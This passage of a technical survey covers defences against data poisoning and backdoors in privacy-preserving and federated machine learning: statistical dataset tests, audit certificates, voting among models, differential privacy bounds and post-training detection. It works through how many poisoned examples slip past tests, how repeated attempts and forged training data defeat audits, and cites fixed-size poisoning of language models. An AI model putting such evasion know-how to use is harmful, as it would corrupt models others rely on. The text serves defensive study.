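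A hospital that knew $\beta$ in advance could load 5 and 4, which also give 36, so the parties draw $\beta$ only after everyone has loaded their data. Two different datasets of $N$ values each give the same result for at most $N$ choices of $\beta$, out of about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, so even with a million values, a cheating hospital has practically no chance of getting the same result. The water plants' proof lacked this connection between the tested data and the training data.

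The statistics themselves are easy to prove. If a hospital claims an average of 12.34, for example, it stores this as 1,234 and proves that

$$1234\,N \;\le\; 100\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j \;<\; 1235\,N$$

The hospital can prove the variance in a similar way from the average of the squares. For a histogram, which counts the records in each group, the hospital gives every record a hidden row with a 1 for its group and a 0 for every other group. It proves that each row is valid, then adds up the rows to get the counts.

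### From averages to combinations

HOLMES supports several standard statistical tests. To compare the averages $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ of two datasets, the t-test divides their difference by the amount of variation to be expected from chance:

$$\frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1 + s_2^2/N_2}} \;\le\; T$$

Here $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of records, and $T$ is 1.645 for large datasets. The paper's formula limits the difference in only one direction, so the first dataset would pass even if its average were far too low. To catch this, the parties would have to run the test in both directions. A z-test compares the averages when the variances are already known, and an F-test compares the variances.

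Pearson's chi-squared test compares a histogram with a reference distribution. If the dataset has $c_j$ records in group $j$ and the reference share of that group is $p_j$, the test adds up the squared differences from the expected counts:

$$\sum_j \frac{(c_j - Np_j)^2}{Np_j}$$

Tests on one column at a time can miss odd combinations. A dataset may have the right share of women and the right share of patients over 80, but no women over 80. Testing combinations requires many more groups. In an example with bank customers, age, job, marital status and education together form 37,500 groups. To hide which group a customer belongs to, the proof has to process all 37,500 groups for each of the 41,188 customers, or about 1.5 billion steps. Chang and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly 100,000 seconds, more than a day.

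They avoid this by replacing the histogram with 200 random sums. Suppose there are only four groups, each with an expected count of 25, and the real counts are 30, 20, 27 and 23. The differences are 5, −5, 2 and −2, and their squares add up to 58. A random sum multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random and adds the results. One choice of signs gives 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 14, with a square of 196, and another gives 5 − 5 − 2 + 2 = 0. Over all possible choices, the squares average exactly 58. With 200 random choices, the average is usually within about 10% of the true sum of squares, however many groups there are.

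For each record, the data holder computes 200 signs from the record's group number and adds them to 200 running totals, so it never has to build the histogram. The signs come from a function that checks whether a number is a perfect square in modular arithmetic, which takes only eight elementary steps in the proof. The parties choose the function's keys after everyone has loaded their data. Otherwise an attacker could look for one of the many changes to the 37,500 counts that leave all 200 totals the same.

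This shortcut works with a simpler version of the chi-squared test, which leaves out the division by each group's expected count, $Np_j$. Ten extra records add 100/5 = 20 to the usual score in a group with an expected count of 5, but only 100/500 = 0.2 in a group with an expected count of 500. In the simpler version they add 100 in either group. The simpler version therefore gives less weight to small groups than the usual test does, which makes poison in a rare group harder to detect.

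### What the tests cost

The table gives times for ten data holders with 100,000 records each. The range check allows 256 possible values, and the test of combinations uses four attributes with ten groups each.

| Method | Range check | Test of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | 31 s | 9 min |
| One proof for all the others (Spartan) | 32 s | 44 min |
| MPC between each pair | 145 s | 1.9 h |
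| MPC among all ten | 43 min | 25 h |

All four methods use the random sums, so the table shows only the gain from proofs. Chang and colleagues report that the random sums are up to 10,000 times faster than a full histogram, though they extrapolated the histogram's times from smaller runs. Spartan, an existing proof system, lets a data holder produce one proof for everybody, so Spartan's running time hardly grows with the number of participants. For the range check, it would probably become faster than HOLMES at 11 participants.

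For two banks with 41,188 customers each, a realistic set of tests took 29 seconds. The test of combinations took 22 seconds, and the check that connects the proofs to the training data took less than a hundredth of a second. With two to ten banks, HOLMES was 77 to 264 times faster than running the same tests under MPC. It also stays secure as long as one participant is honest, whereas the fast three-server protocols need an honest majority.

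### One hundred poisons among 10,000 examples

Chang and colleagues also measured how much data someone has to change before a test fails. They drew 40,000 values with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, split them in half, and changed randomly chosen values in one half by 1. The tests of the mean failed once about 10% of the values had changed, the F-test at about 13%, and the chi-squared tests at about 5%. Each change was a tenth of a standard deviation, so these tests are quite sensitive to small errors that affect many records.

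Attackers often need far fewer records. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples with a standard deviation of 1, and the expected average is known. The average of 10,000 honest examples varies by chance with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so a test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest datasets has to allow shifts of up to 1.96 × 0.01, or about 0.02. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each is displaced by 1.5, the average shifts by 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, and the dataset passes the test about 68% of the time.

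A test on the variance does no better, because the poisons raise the variance by about 0.022 and a 5% test has to allow about 0.028. The attacker can also make detection less likely by leaving out a few honest examples with high values, which brings the average back to its expected value.

More data make the test more sensitive to the share of poison, but also leave room for a larger number of poisons. With $N$ examples and poisons displaced by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the shift reaches the threshold when the number of poisons is

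$$m = \frac{1.96\,\sqrt{N}}{\Delta}$$

| Examples | Poisons needed to reach the threshold ($\Delta = 1.5$) | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 131 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,307 | 0.13% |
| 100,000,000 | 13,067 | 0.013% |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, it becomes easier to hide as the dataset grows. HOLMES can also save time by testing a random sample of the records, but this weakens the test. Testing 1,000 of the 10,000 examples raises the threshold from 0.02 to 0.06. Chang and colleagues say that their protocol offers no formal guarantee against poisoning, and they suggest adding statistics that extreme values cannot distort.

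### Who decides what is normal

Every test of this kind needs a reference to compare the data with, and HOLMES leaves that choice to the participants. Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to decide which tests an application needs. In their banking example, one test compares customers' ages with the national census. A bank that serves mainly students would fail this test even if its data were accurate.

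Honest data holders who specialise are the main difficulty, as they are for rules that judge updates. Suppose the reference average age is 50, with a standard deviation of 20 years. A general hospital with 10,000 patients and an average age of 51 is 0.05 standard deviations away, which is five times the variation expected by chance, so it would fail the test almost every time. A clinic for the elderly with an average age of 60 would be even more certain to fail. With enough data, almost every real hospital differs measurably from any reference.

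The group could instead allow a fixed difference, such as ten years. The clinic would then pass, but so would an attacker who shifted a third of the records in an otherwise typical dataset by 1.5 standard deviations, because this would move the average by 0.5 standard deviations, or ten years.

Comparing similar organisations reduces this problem. A children's hospital could be tested against other children's hospitals, if enough of them take part. The group can also test properties that shouldn't depend on the patients, such as the brightness of X-rays or the units of a blood test. These tests mainly help detect technical faults.

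The source of the reference also matters. If one member supplies it, that member's errors become the standard, and a member who wants to exclude a competitor can choose a reference that doesn't match the competitor's customers. If the group pools everyone's data, poison shifts the reference, just as it shifted the cut-off in the filter on 100 numbers. A public reference avoids both problems, but an attacker can study it in advance.

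Running many tests also makes an honest member more likely to fail at least one. The bank records have 21 attributes. If each were tested independently with a 5% false alarm rate, an honest bank would pass every test only 34% of the time. Lowering each test's false alarm rate to about 0.24% would bring the overall rate back to 5%, but would also raise the threshold in the earlier example from 0.02 to 0.03. Two hundred poisons displaced by 1.5 would then have an even chance of passing.

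### Proving the make-up of training data

A regulator or a buyer may want to know whether a model's training data represent the population. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model's owner can prove a property of the data, such as that half of the records are about women, without showing the records.

Their method that needs the least computation examines the model. The verifier trains about 1,000 models on its own data, varying the share of women, then trains a classifier to infer that share from a model's first layer. This worked perfectly on census data when the required share was 0% or 100%. When the required share was 40% to 60%, it accepted only 13% of the models that met the requirement, at a setting that wrongly accepted 5% of those that didn't. Owners could also fool the classifier by slightly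 altering the first layer. Training the classifier on altered models helped, but on census data it still accepted up to 35% of them.

The second method uses two servers that hold shares of the training data. They count the relevant records, compare the result with the requirement, and then train the model on the same shares, so the owner can't switch datasets after the count. The count is exact and needs 0.01 GB of traffic. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and used 229 to 1,438 GB of traffic. This method also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't collude.

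Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the classifier with the servers' check. The verifier can set the classifier to accept few bad models and let rejected owners appeal to the servers, or set it to reject few good models and have the servers check a random selection of those it accepts. In a joint training project under MPC, the data are already secret-shared, so a count adds almost no work. But the diagnoses can be wrong even when the proportion of women is correct, and the servers can't check whether each patient's sex was recorded correctly.

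### Certificates that fail on new data

A mathematically sound proof can still certify the wrong property. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that a hidden model is accurate or fair. The proof covers the model's behaviour on a particular set of audit data, but the auditor wants to know how the model will behave on new cases.

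If the company knows the audit data before it has to commit to a model, it can exploit this difference without breaking the cryptography. It forges training data so that a model trained by the agreed procedure does well in the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. In another, a model that seemed almost perfectly fair in the audit treated men and women very differently afterwards.

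Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The papers describing three of these six are unclear about when the company sees the audit data, but they suggest using public datasets, which the company could obtain beforehand. The experiments mostly used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

Statistical tests on the training data, including the kind in HOLMES and in the work of Duddu and colleagues, may not be a remedy. Luck and colleagues prove that a company can forge training data that pass a t-test against the audit data on every feature and still have the intended effect. Their proof covers a broad class of histogram-based tests. They think other tests are unlikely to do better but leave the question open.

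The company in this attack controls all the training data, while a hospital in a joint project controls only its own part and has less influence on the model. The tests have the same weakness when applied to the hospital's dataset. HOLMES gives some protection by keeping the tests secret until everyone has loaded their data, but this doesn't help much if the reference is a national census.

The proposed repair is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh audit data. With 10,000 fresh examples and a required error rate of at most 5%, the auditor can accept models with up to 7% errors in the audit. An accepted model's true error rate is then at most 9%, except with a probability below 0.1%. With 40,000 examples, the acceptance threshold falls to 6% and the limit on the true error rate falls to 7%.

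Unless the auditor hides its data with MPC, the company sees them during the proof, so the auditor needs new data for every audit. The repair works only for properties that the auditor can measure on its own data. It does not cover claims about the training data, such as a claim that the company trained with differential privacy, because the company chooses those data. Like other tests on ordinary examples, the audit would probably miss a backdoor.

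### Limiting the number of attempts

Repeated attempts help an attacker get a bad dataset accepted. In the case with 10,000 examples and a threshold of 0.02, a dataset with 200 poisons displaced by 1.5 passes about 15% of the time. An attacker who can try ten times, with a new selection of honest examples each time, has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. HOLMES therefore holds participants to the data they first loaded, even if they drop out after seeing the tests and claim that their network failed. This is harder to enforce when hospitals have a legitimate reason to submit new records every month.

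Repeated tests also threaten the data holder's privacy. Chang and colleagues describe a medical study in which a dishonest participant wants to know the average effectiveness of another participant's drug. The dishonest participant asks whether the average is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes. If the tests can ask whether the average is above a chosen value, seven are enough to find it to two decimal places. Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or allowing only harmless ones, such as whether the average age is below 150.

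Even a single test can reveal more than its result when many people each send one message to a server. In *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Kurri, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) consider a server that should learn only which of two classes a distribution belongs to. For example, suppose 50% of people in a normal population have some characteristic, and either 30% or 70% do in an unusual one. The server should learn whether the population is unusual, but not whether the share is 30% or 70%.

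If the participants share no secret, a test cannot let the server recognise an unusual population without also letting it tell a 30% share from a 70% share. The server can replace a random half of the messages with simulated ones from a 30% population and run the test on the mixture. If the real share was 30%, the mixture still looks like 30%, and the test gives "unusual". If it was 70%, the mixture looks like 50%, and the test gives "normal".

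A random bit known to all the participants but not to the server solves the problem in this example. If the bit is 1, everyone reports the opposite of the truth, so the server can't tell 30% from 70%, while 50% stays 50%. Kurri and colleagues assume that all participants are honest. Even with a million phones, one owner could reveal the direction by giving the server the bit.

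## Limiting the damage without finding the bad examples

Filters and dataset tests try to keep poisoned examples out of training. Other defences limit how far the examples that get in can change the model's answers, without anyone having to recognise them. One way is to train many models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among their answers, so that a malicious data holder can spoil only one vote. Another is to add enough noise to the training that a few records hardly affect the result.

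### One vote for each data holder

Ordinary training under MPC uses all the data to train a single model, so one holder's poisoned data can spoil it. In response, Chaudhari and colleagues designed SafeNet, which trains a separate model for each data holder.

Each data holder first sets aside some of its examples (10% in the experiments) as validation data. It trains a model on the rest using its own computers, where the data are readable. It then splits the model and the validation data into shares and sends these to the servers. The servers pool everyone's validation data and measure each model's accuracy on them without seeing the models or the data. Model $i$ gets a hidden bit $b_i$, which is 1 if its accuracy is above an agreed threshold $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise.

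To classify a new input $x$, the servers run all $m$ models on it and count the votes for each label $y$, leaving out the models that failed:

$$c_y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,\mathbf{1}[M_i(x)=y]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[M_i(x)=y]$ is 1 if model $i$ chooses label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The person who asked for the prediction receives the label with the most votes, and nobody learns which models the servers left out.

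The attacker in this design may control up to $t$ of the $m$ data holders, coordinate their attacks, and corrupt as many servers as the MPC protocol tolerates. A malicious data holder can submit any model it likes, even one it didn't train. This gives it more freedom than in ordinary MPC training, but its model still gets only one vote.

The vote provides most of the protection against backdoors, because a backdoored model does well on ordinary validation examples and so usually passes the threshold. The threshold mainly removes useless models, whether their owners are malicious or just have unsuitable data.

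### How many bad votes a prediction can tolerate

Suppose the models of 20 hospitals vote on an X-ray, 14 for "pneumonia" and six for "healthy". An attacker who takes over a hospital that voted "pneumonia" can move its vote to "healthy", which narrows the gap by two. After three such changes the result is 11 to nine, and after four it is a tie. No three hospitals can therefore change the label. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the vote counts of the two leading labels, the number of poisoned data holders that a prediction can tolerate is

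$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1-c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

which here is 8/2 − 1 = 3. A clear X-ray with a vote of 19 to one tolerates eight poisoned hospitals, and a doubtful one with 11 to nine tolerates none. Such a guarantee is called a certificate. It holds for every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct.

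The formula counts votes that change, but the attacker can also try to remove votes. Malicious data holders supply part of the validation data, so they can add mislabelled examples that lower the measured accuracy of honest models. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore need a second proof showing when honest models will still pass the threshold.

In the paper's example, two of ten data holders are poisoned and the accuracy threshold is 0.3. In the worst case, an honest model gets every poisoned validation example wrong, which is a fifth of all validation examples. It still passes if the honest examples it gets wrong make up less than half of all validation examples, or less than 62.5% of the honest ones.

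The vote sets a stricter limit. The two poisoned models always vote for the wrong label, and five wrong votes out of ten are enough to spoil a prediction, so fewer than three of the eight honest models may be wrong. If each of them has an error rate of $p$, an average of $8p$ are wrong. Keeping this average below three requires

$$p < \frac{m-2t}{2(m-t)} = \frac{10-4}{2\times 8} = 0.375$$

If error rates are below 37.5%, about ten validation examples from each data holder are enough for all the honest models to pass with 99% probability.

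An error rate just under this limit would still give poor results. If the honest models make mistakes independently, as the proof assumes, the chance that fewer than three of the eight are wrong is only 37% at an error rate of 37.5%. That chance rises to 80% at an error rate of 20%, and to 96% at 10%. Real models also tend to make the same mistakes, because a blurred X-ray is difficult for all of them.

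### Results with one poisoned data holder

In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s with 20 data holders, one of them poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time under ordinary MPC training and 0% under SafeNet. SafeNet kept the rate at 0% with up to nine poisoned data holders. The next table shows harder tasks, again with one poisoned data holder. In the targeted attacks, the attacker picks 100 test images in advance, either images that a model classifies with high confidence or images that it classifies with low confidence.

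| Task | Attack | Success, ordinary MPC | Success, SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, 20 data holders | Backdoor | 100% | 4% |
| | Targeted, confident images | 83% | 1% |
| | Targeted, doubtful images | 90% | 10% |
| Clothing, 10 data holders | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| | Targeted, confident images | 100% | 0% |
| | Targeted, doubtful images | 100% | 32% |

The attacks work best on doubtful images because the honest models disagree about them, so one vote can decide the result. Some of these images would probably have received a wrong label even without an attack.

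SafeNet is also faster to train, because the slow part of the work happens on readable data. In a test with four servers and protection against one malicious server, ordinary MPC training of a clothing classifier with three hidden layers took 1,392 seconds for each pass over the data. SafeNet took 356 seconds in total. If ordinary training needs ten passes, SafeNet is 39 times faster and needs 36 times less communication. These times cover only the work under MPC, not the data holders' own training. With a much smaller network for census data, SafeNet was about 13 times faster, again assuming ten passes for ordinary training.

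Predictions become slower because the servers have to run every model. In the clothing test, a prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. The data holders can avoid most of this slowdown if they all start from the same public network and retrain only its last layer. The servers then run the shared layers once and the last layer ten times. With this method, predictions were 1.6 times slower than with a single model.

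Ten data holders used this shortcut on CIFAR-10. Without poisoning, SafeNet classified 62.8% of the images correctly, compared with 65% for a network retrained on the combined data. Its guaranteed accuracy was 51.9% against one poisoned data holder and 39.8% against two, which few people would accept in a classifier. The data holders' models were wrong on 46% of the images on average, above the limit for $p$ even with one poisoned data holder (44%). The certificates for individual images still hold, because they depend on the votes actually cast.

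### When voting works badly

Voting needs an honest majority, and each honest data holder must have enough data to train a fairly good model alone. Suppose 20 hospitals have five patients each with a rare disease. A model trained on all 100 patients might learn to recognise the disease, while 20 models trained on five patients each might all miss it. If instead only three of the 20 hospitals have treated the disease, their models may recognise it but will lose the vote 17 to three. Taking the median of model updates discards minority contributions in much the same way.

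The data also can't differ too much between data holders. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by giving each one a different mixture of clothing types. SafeNet's protection held when the mixtures were fairly uneven but failed when they were extreme. In the extreme case, the models' average accuracy on the pooled validation data was only 17%. Chaudhari and colleagues see this low accuracy as a useful warning, because SafeNet is quick to train and the data holders can still switch to ordinary MPC training. But they would then lose the protection against poisoning.

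Voting also doesn't help against mistakes that everyone makes. If all 20 hospitals use the same faulty software to label their X-rays, their models will learn the same error and may vote for it unanimously, which would give the wrong answer the strongest possible certificate.

A data holder without the computers to train a model can ask the servers to train one on its shares. With two such data holders out of ten, SafeNet was only 1.8 times faster than ordinary MPC training. The hospitals also don't get a single model to keep. They could ask the servers to reveal all the models, but each was trained on one hospital's data and may expose information about its patients.

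### Voting among groups of phones

One phone rarely has enough data to train a useful model, so *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses groups of data holders. The server picks many groups at random, trains a model with each group by ordinary federated learning, and takes a majority vote among the models.

One malicious member can ruin a group's model, so the certificate depends on how many groups contain one. If $t$ of $m$ data holders are malicious and each group has $s$ members, the share of possible groups without a malicious member is $\binom{m-t}{s}/\binom{m}{s}$. In the worst case, every other group switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The label is safe if the two labels' shares of the vote, $p_1$ and $p_2$, satisfy

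$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{m-t}{s}}{\binom{m}{s}}\right)$$

With 1,000 data holders, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, about 18% of the groups contain a malicious member. The gap must therefore be more than 37 percentage points, such as 70% to 30%.

In a test on handwritten digits with these numbers and 500 groups, 88% of the test images were classified correctly and had a certificate against 20 malicious data holders. With 61 malicious data holders, no image had a certificate, because even a unanimous vote isn't enough once the calculation accounts for the server training only 500 of the possible groups. Larger groups give more accurate models, but they are also more likely to include an attacker, so the certificates fail with fewer attackers.

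*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) improved on this by putting each data holder in only one group, which the server chooses from their ID. With random groups of ten, each data holder helps train five of the 500 models on average, so 20 malicious data holders can affect about 100 models. With separate groups, affecting 100 models takes 100 malicious data holders. On handwritten digits, the certified accuracy was 81% with 100 malicious data holders among 1,000. These groups had two members on average, with about 120 digits between them. A model can learn to read digits reasonably well from that many examples, but most other tasks probably need more.

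SafeNet uses the same voting rule as random groups with one member each. Chaudhari and colleagues compared the two systems on the handwriting of 100 people, with 100 models in each system and random groups of two or four. SafeNet had the higher certified accuracy when many data holders were malicious. It also protects the models better, because they stay in secret shares. In a federated group of two, the server sees the sum of the two updates even with secure aggregation, so either member can help the server work out the other's update.

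These certificates are hard to use with millions of phones, because the number of groups limits how many malicious phones they can tolerate. If a million phones form 500 groups, 250 malicious phones (0.025% of the total) in different groups can control half of the votes. To tolerate 10,000 malicious phones, or 1%, the server would need more than 20,000 models, one per group. An attacker would probably need more than one phone to take over a group of 2,000, especially if the group combines its updates with a robust rule such as the median, but the certificate assumes that one is enough.

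### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, even a poisoned record that looks normal. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used this to prove that an attacker who changes only a few records cannot get arbitrarily close to their goal.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of records grows. Let $D$ be the clean data and $D'$ the same data after an attacker has changed $k$ records. Let $E$ be something that the attacker wants, for example that the trained model $\mathcal{M}$ labels a certain X-ray "healthy". The guarantee for one record has a strength $\varepsilon$ and a small extra allowance $\delta$. Applying it $k$ times gives the group-privacy formula:

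$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in E] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in E] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of giving the X-ray the wrong label, and $\delta$ is zero. The table shows how high an attacker can raise that chance.

| Poisoned records | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
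| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 15% | No limit |
| 70 | No limit | No limit |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives more than 100% at seven poisoned records, so it no longer provides a limit. A $\delta$ of 0.00001 would add 1.4 percentage points to the figure for 50 records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Souly and colleagues' experiments used 250 poisoned documents, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.028 to provide any limit against that many records. That requires a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate, and privacy, robustness and accuracy are hard to combine in any case.

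The real protection may be better than the formula suggests. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two kinds of differentially private training. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allows. The researchers don't know whether differential privacy is a stronger defence than anyone has proved or whether there are better attacks that they didn't find.

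### Records and data holders

A guarantee for each record gives little protection against a malicious hospital, which can change all its records at once. If it has 1,000 records and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for each, the factor in the formula is $e^{100}$. Cao and colleagues make the same objection to certificates from ordinary training, which hold only for a limited number of poisoned examples.

Differential privacy can instead protect each data holder's whole contribution if the server limits the length of every model update before adding noise to the total. In the formula, $k$ is then the number of malicious data holders, however many records each has poisoned. This works only if the server, or a group of servers under MPC, actually applies the limit and adds the noise.

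Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, calculate how many malicious data holders a prediction can tolerate under this kind of privacy. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the model's average confidence in its first and second choice of label, where the average is over the random noise in training. The label stays the same if the number of malicious data holders is less than

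$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_1(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

If $\delta$ is zero, this becomes $\ln(F_1/F_2)/(2\varepsilon)$. With confidences of 80% and 10% and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $K$ is 2.08, so the prediction tolerates two malicious data holders. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would raise that to ten if the confidences stayed the same, but the extra noise makes the model less certain. If the confidences fall to 35% and 25%, $K$ is only 1.7, and the prediction tolerates one. Xie and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that moderately strong privacy gave better certificates than very strong privacy. They also found that predictions tolerated fewer attackers when the data were more heterogeneous.

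*CRFL*, an earlier federated defence, limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. Cao and colleagues point out that its certificate covers only one particular backdoor attack and assumes that malicious data holders change their data by a limited amount. A single data holder can break it by using a different attack or changing its data by more than that amount.

Whether a guarantee should count records or data holders depends on how the poison is spread among the holders. If one hospital contributes 250 poisoned documents, SafeNet loses one vote, while a guarantee for each record must cover 250 changes. If someone sends one poisoned message to each of 250 phones, both kinds of guarantee must cover 250 changes. In that case, protecting whole data holders usually reduces accuracy more without stopping any more poison, because hiding all of a person's data takes more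 noise than hiding one message.

Chaudhari and colleagues can also add noise to SafeNet's vote counts, so that a prediction reveals little about any one data holder. Replacing one model changes at most two of the counts, by one vote each, so noise with a scale of $2/\varepsilon$ is enough. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 votes, which matters little in a vote among 100 hospitals but can easily change the result among ten. The noise also makes the certificate probabilistic, because nobody sees the exact gap between the labels' vote counts. The privacy guarantee covers only one prediction. By the simplest accounting, which adds up the privacy losses, 100 predictions with $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of 100, which provides practically no protection.

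### Poisoned data and altered inputs together

SafeNet's certificate covers changes to the training data but not a trigger in the input. If an attacker adds a trigger to an X-ray, the certificate can show that the poisoned hospitals didn't change the altered X-ray's predicted label. The original X-ray might still have received a different label, because the trigger may also change the predictions of the honest hospitals' models.

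Two papers from 2026 certify both changes together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines randomness in training with noise on the input at prediction time. A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes such a combination only roughly, so the method keeps track of the smallest $\delta$ for every possible $\varepsilon$, written $\delta(\varepsilon)$. If the leading label has a probability of at least $p_1$ and the runner-up at most $p_2$, the prediction is safe when

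$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big) > 1$$

The first term is the lowest probability an attack could give the leading label. The second is 1 minus the highest probability it could give the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the leading label must still be ahead. The method works with differentially private training and with votes among models trained on separate parts of a dataset. The paper tests both on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

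*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains models on random samples of the data and adds noise to the examples, their labels and the input. Sampling helps because many samples contain no poison. If ten of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random examples, about 90% of the samples are clean, and an attack can affect only the models trained on the other 10%. The noise limits how much the poisoned examples affect those models.

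Their certificate sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, how far the attacker changes each one, and how far the attacker changes the input, so an engineer can see, for instance, how many more poisoned examples a model tolerates if each change is smaller. Earlier certificates usually gave a single number for one kind of change.

A drawback of this approach for private data is that it counts examples rather than data holders, so one hospital that rewrites all its records could exceed the limit alone. Training would also be slow under MPC, because the servers would have to train many models on random samples of secret-shared data. SafeNet avoids this by having each hospital train its own model.

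## Finding out after training that hidden data were bad

Some bad examples will get past every filter, and votes and noise limit the harm only up to a certain number of them. The people who run the training then have to notice that the model is faulty, find out whose data caused the fault, and repair the model, all without reading the data.

### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

Suppose a model correctly classifies 92% of the 10,000 pictures in a test set. A backdoor makes it label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and the test set has 30 such cars. If the model used to get all 30 right, its accuracy falls from 92% to 91.7%. Nobody would notice that drop, because chance alone makes measured accuracy vary by about 0.3 points from one test set to another. If the trigger is a mark that only the attacker adds, the test set contains no triggered pictures and accuracy doesn't fall, and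 in Escudero and colleagues' attack it rose.

The error rate on cars alone rises from 8% to 11%. This is easier to notice because chance moves that figure by only about 0.9 points, so engineers should check the error rate for each class separately. But to do this they need test pictures that resemble the private data, and in private training only the data holders have those.

### Letting data holders vote on each model

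In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), data holders test each new shared model on their own data and vote on it. They see only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation.

In each round, the server picks ten data holders at random and sends them the new model and about 20 earlier ones. Each voter measures two error rates for every class $y$: the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but get another label, and the share that get the label $y$ wrongly. It then computes how much each rate changed between consecutive models $f$ and $f'$:

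$$v_y = \text{err}_y(f) - \text{err}_y(f')$$

With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives 20 numbers. An honest round usually changes these numbers only slightly, while a new backdoor tends to disturb one or two classes. The voter therefore checks whether the latest 20 numbers are unusually far from those of earlier steps and, if they are, votes to reject the model. If enough voters reject it, the server discards the new model and continues from the previous one.

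The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, with the striped-background backdoor, and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. None of the voters had examples of the backdoor. The table shows results when only data holders voted and a rejection required five votes.

| Earlier steps compared | CIFAR-10, false alarms | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, false alarms | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
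|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

With 20 earlier steps the method worked very well, but with ten it missed every attack on FEMNIST. An operator who had never seen an attack on the system would find it hard to choose the right number of steps. Each setting was tested with only a few attacks in five runs. The FEMNIST attack relabelled a whole class, which is much easier to notice than a rare trigger. Voting worked better than a test by the server alone, which raised false alarms in 11% to 19% of honest rounds on CIFAR-10 with 20 earlier steps.

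Andreina and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who adjusts the poisoned update until it passes the test on the attacker's own data. The voters still caught at least 95% of these attacks, because the attacker couldn't check the model against the voters' private data.

Voters can accept a poisoned model or reject a good one. In the worst case, half of the voters failed to notice an adjusted attack. If three of the ten voters are malicious and half of the seven honest ones miss the backdoor, at most four vote to reject the model, and with a quorum of five the server accepts it. A quorum of four could catch this model, but it would also let three malicious voters and one honest mistake block a good one. If 20% of all data holders are malicious, five or more of the ten voters will be malicious in about 3% of rounds, and in those rounds they can block any model even with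 a quorum of five.

Voters also compare each model with the ones before it, so a fault that has been in the data from the first round produces no sudden change. If an app update inverts the pixels on every phone, it inverts the voters' test pictures too, so the model seems to work. When voters reject a model, the engineers don't learn who caused the problem or what it was, and the whole round's honest updates are discarded.

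Sending the earlier models also uses a lot of bandwidth. For a 10 MB model, each selected data holder must download about 200 MB, or about 20 MB with compression. A hospital may accept this, but a phone's owner would probably object.

### Synthetic examples for debugging

An engineer who suspects a bug wants to look at examples. Augenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, let engineers inspect artificial examples instead of the private ones. The phones jointly train a generative model by federated learning with differential privacy, and the model then produces new text or pictures resembling its training data.

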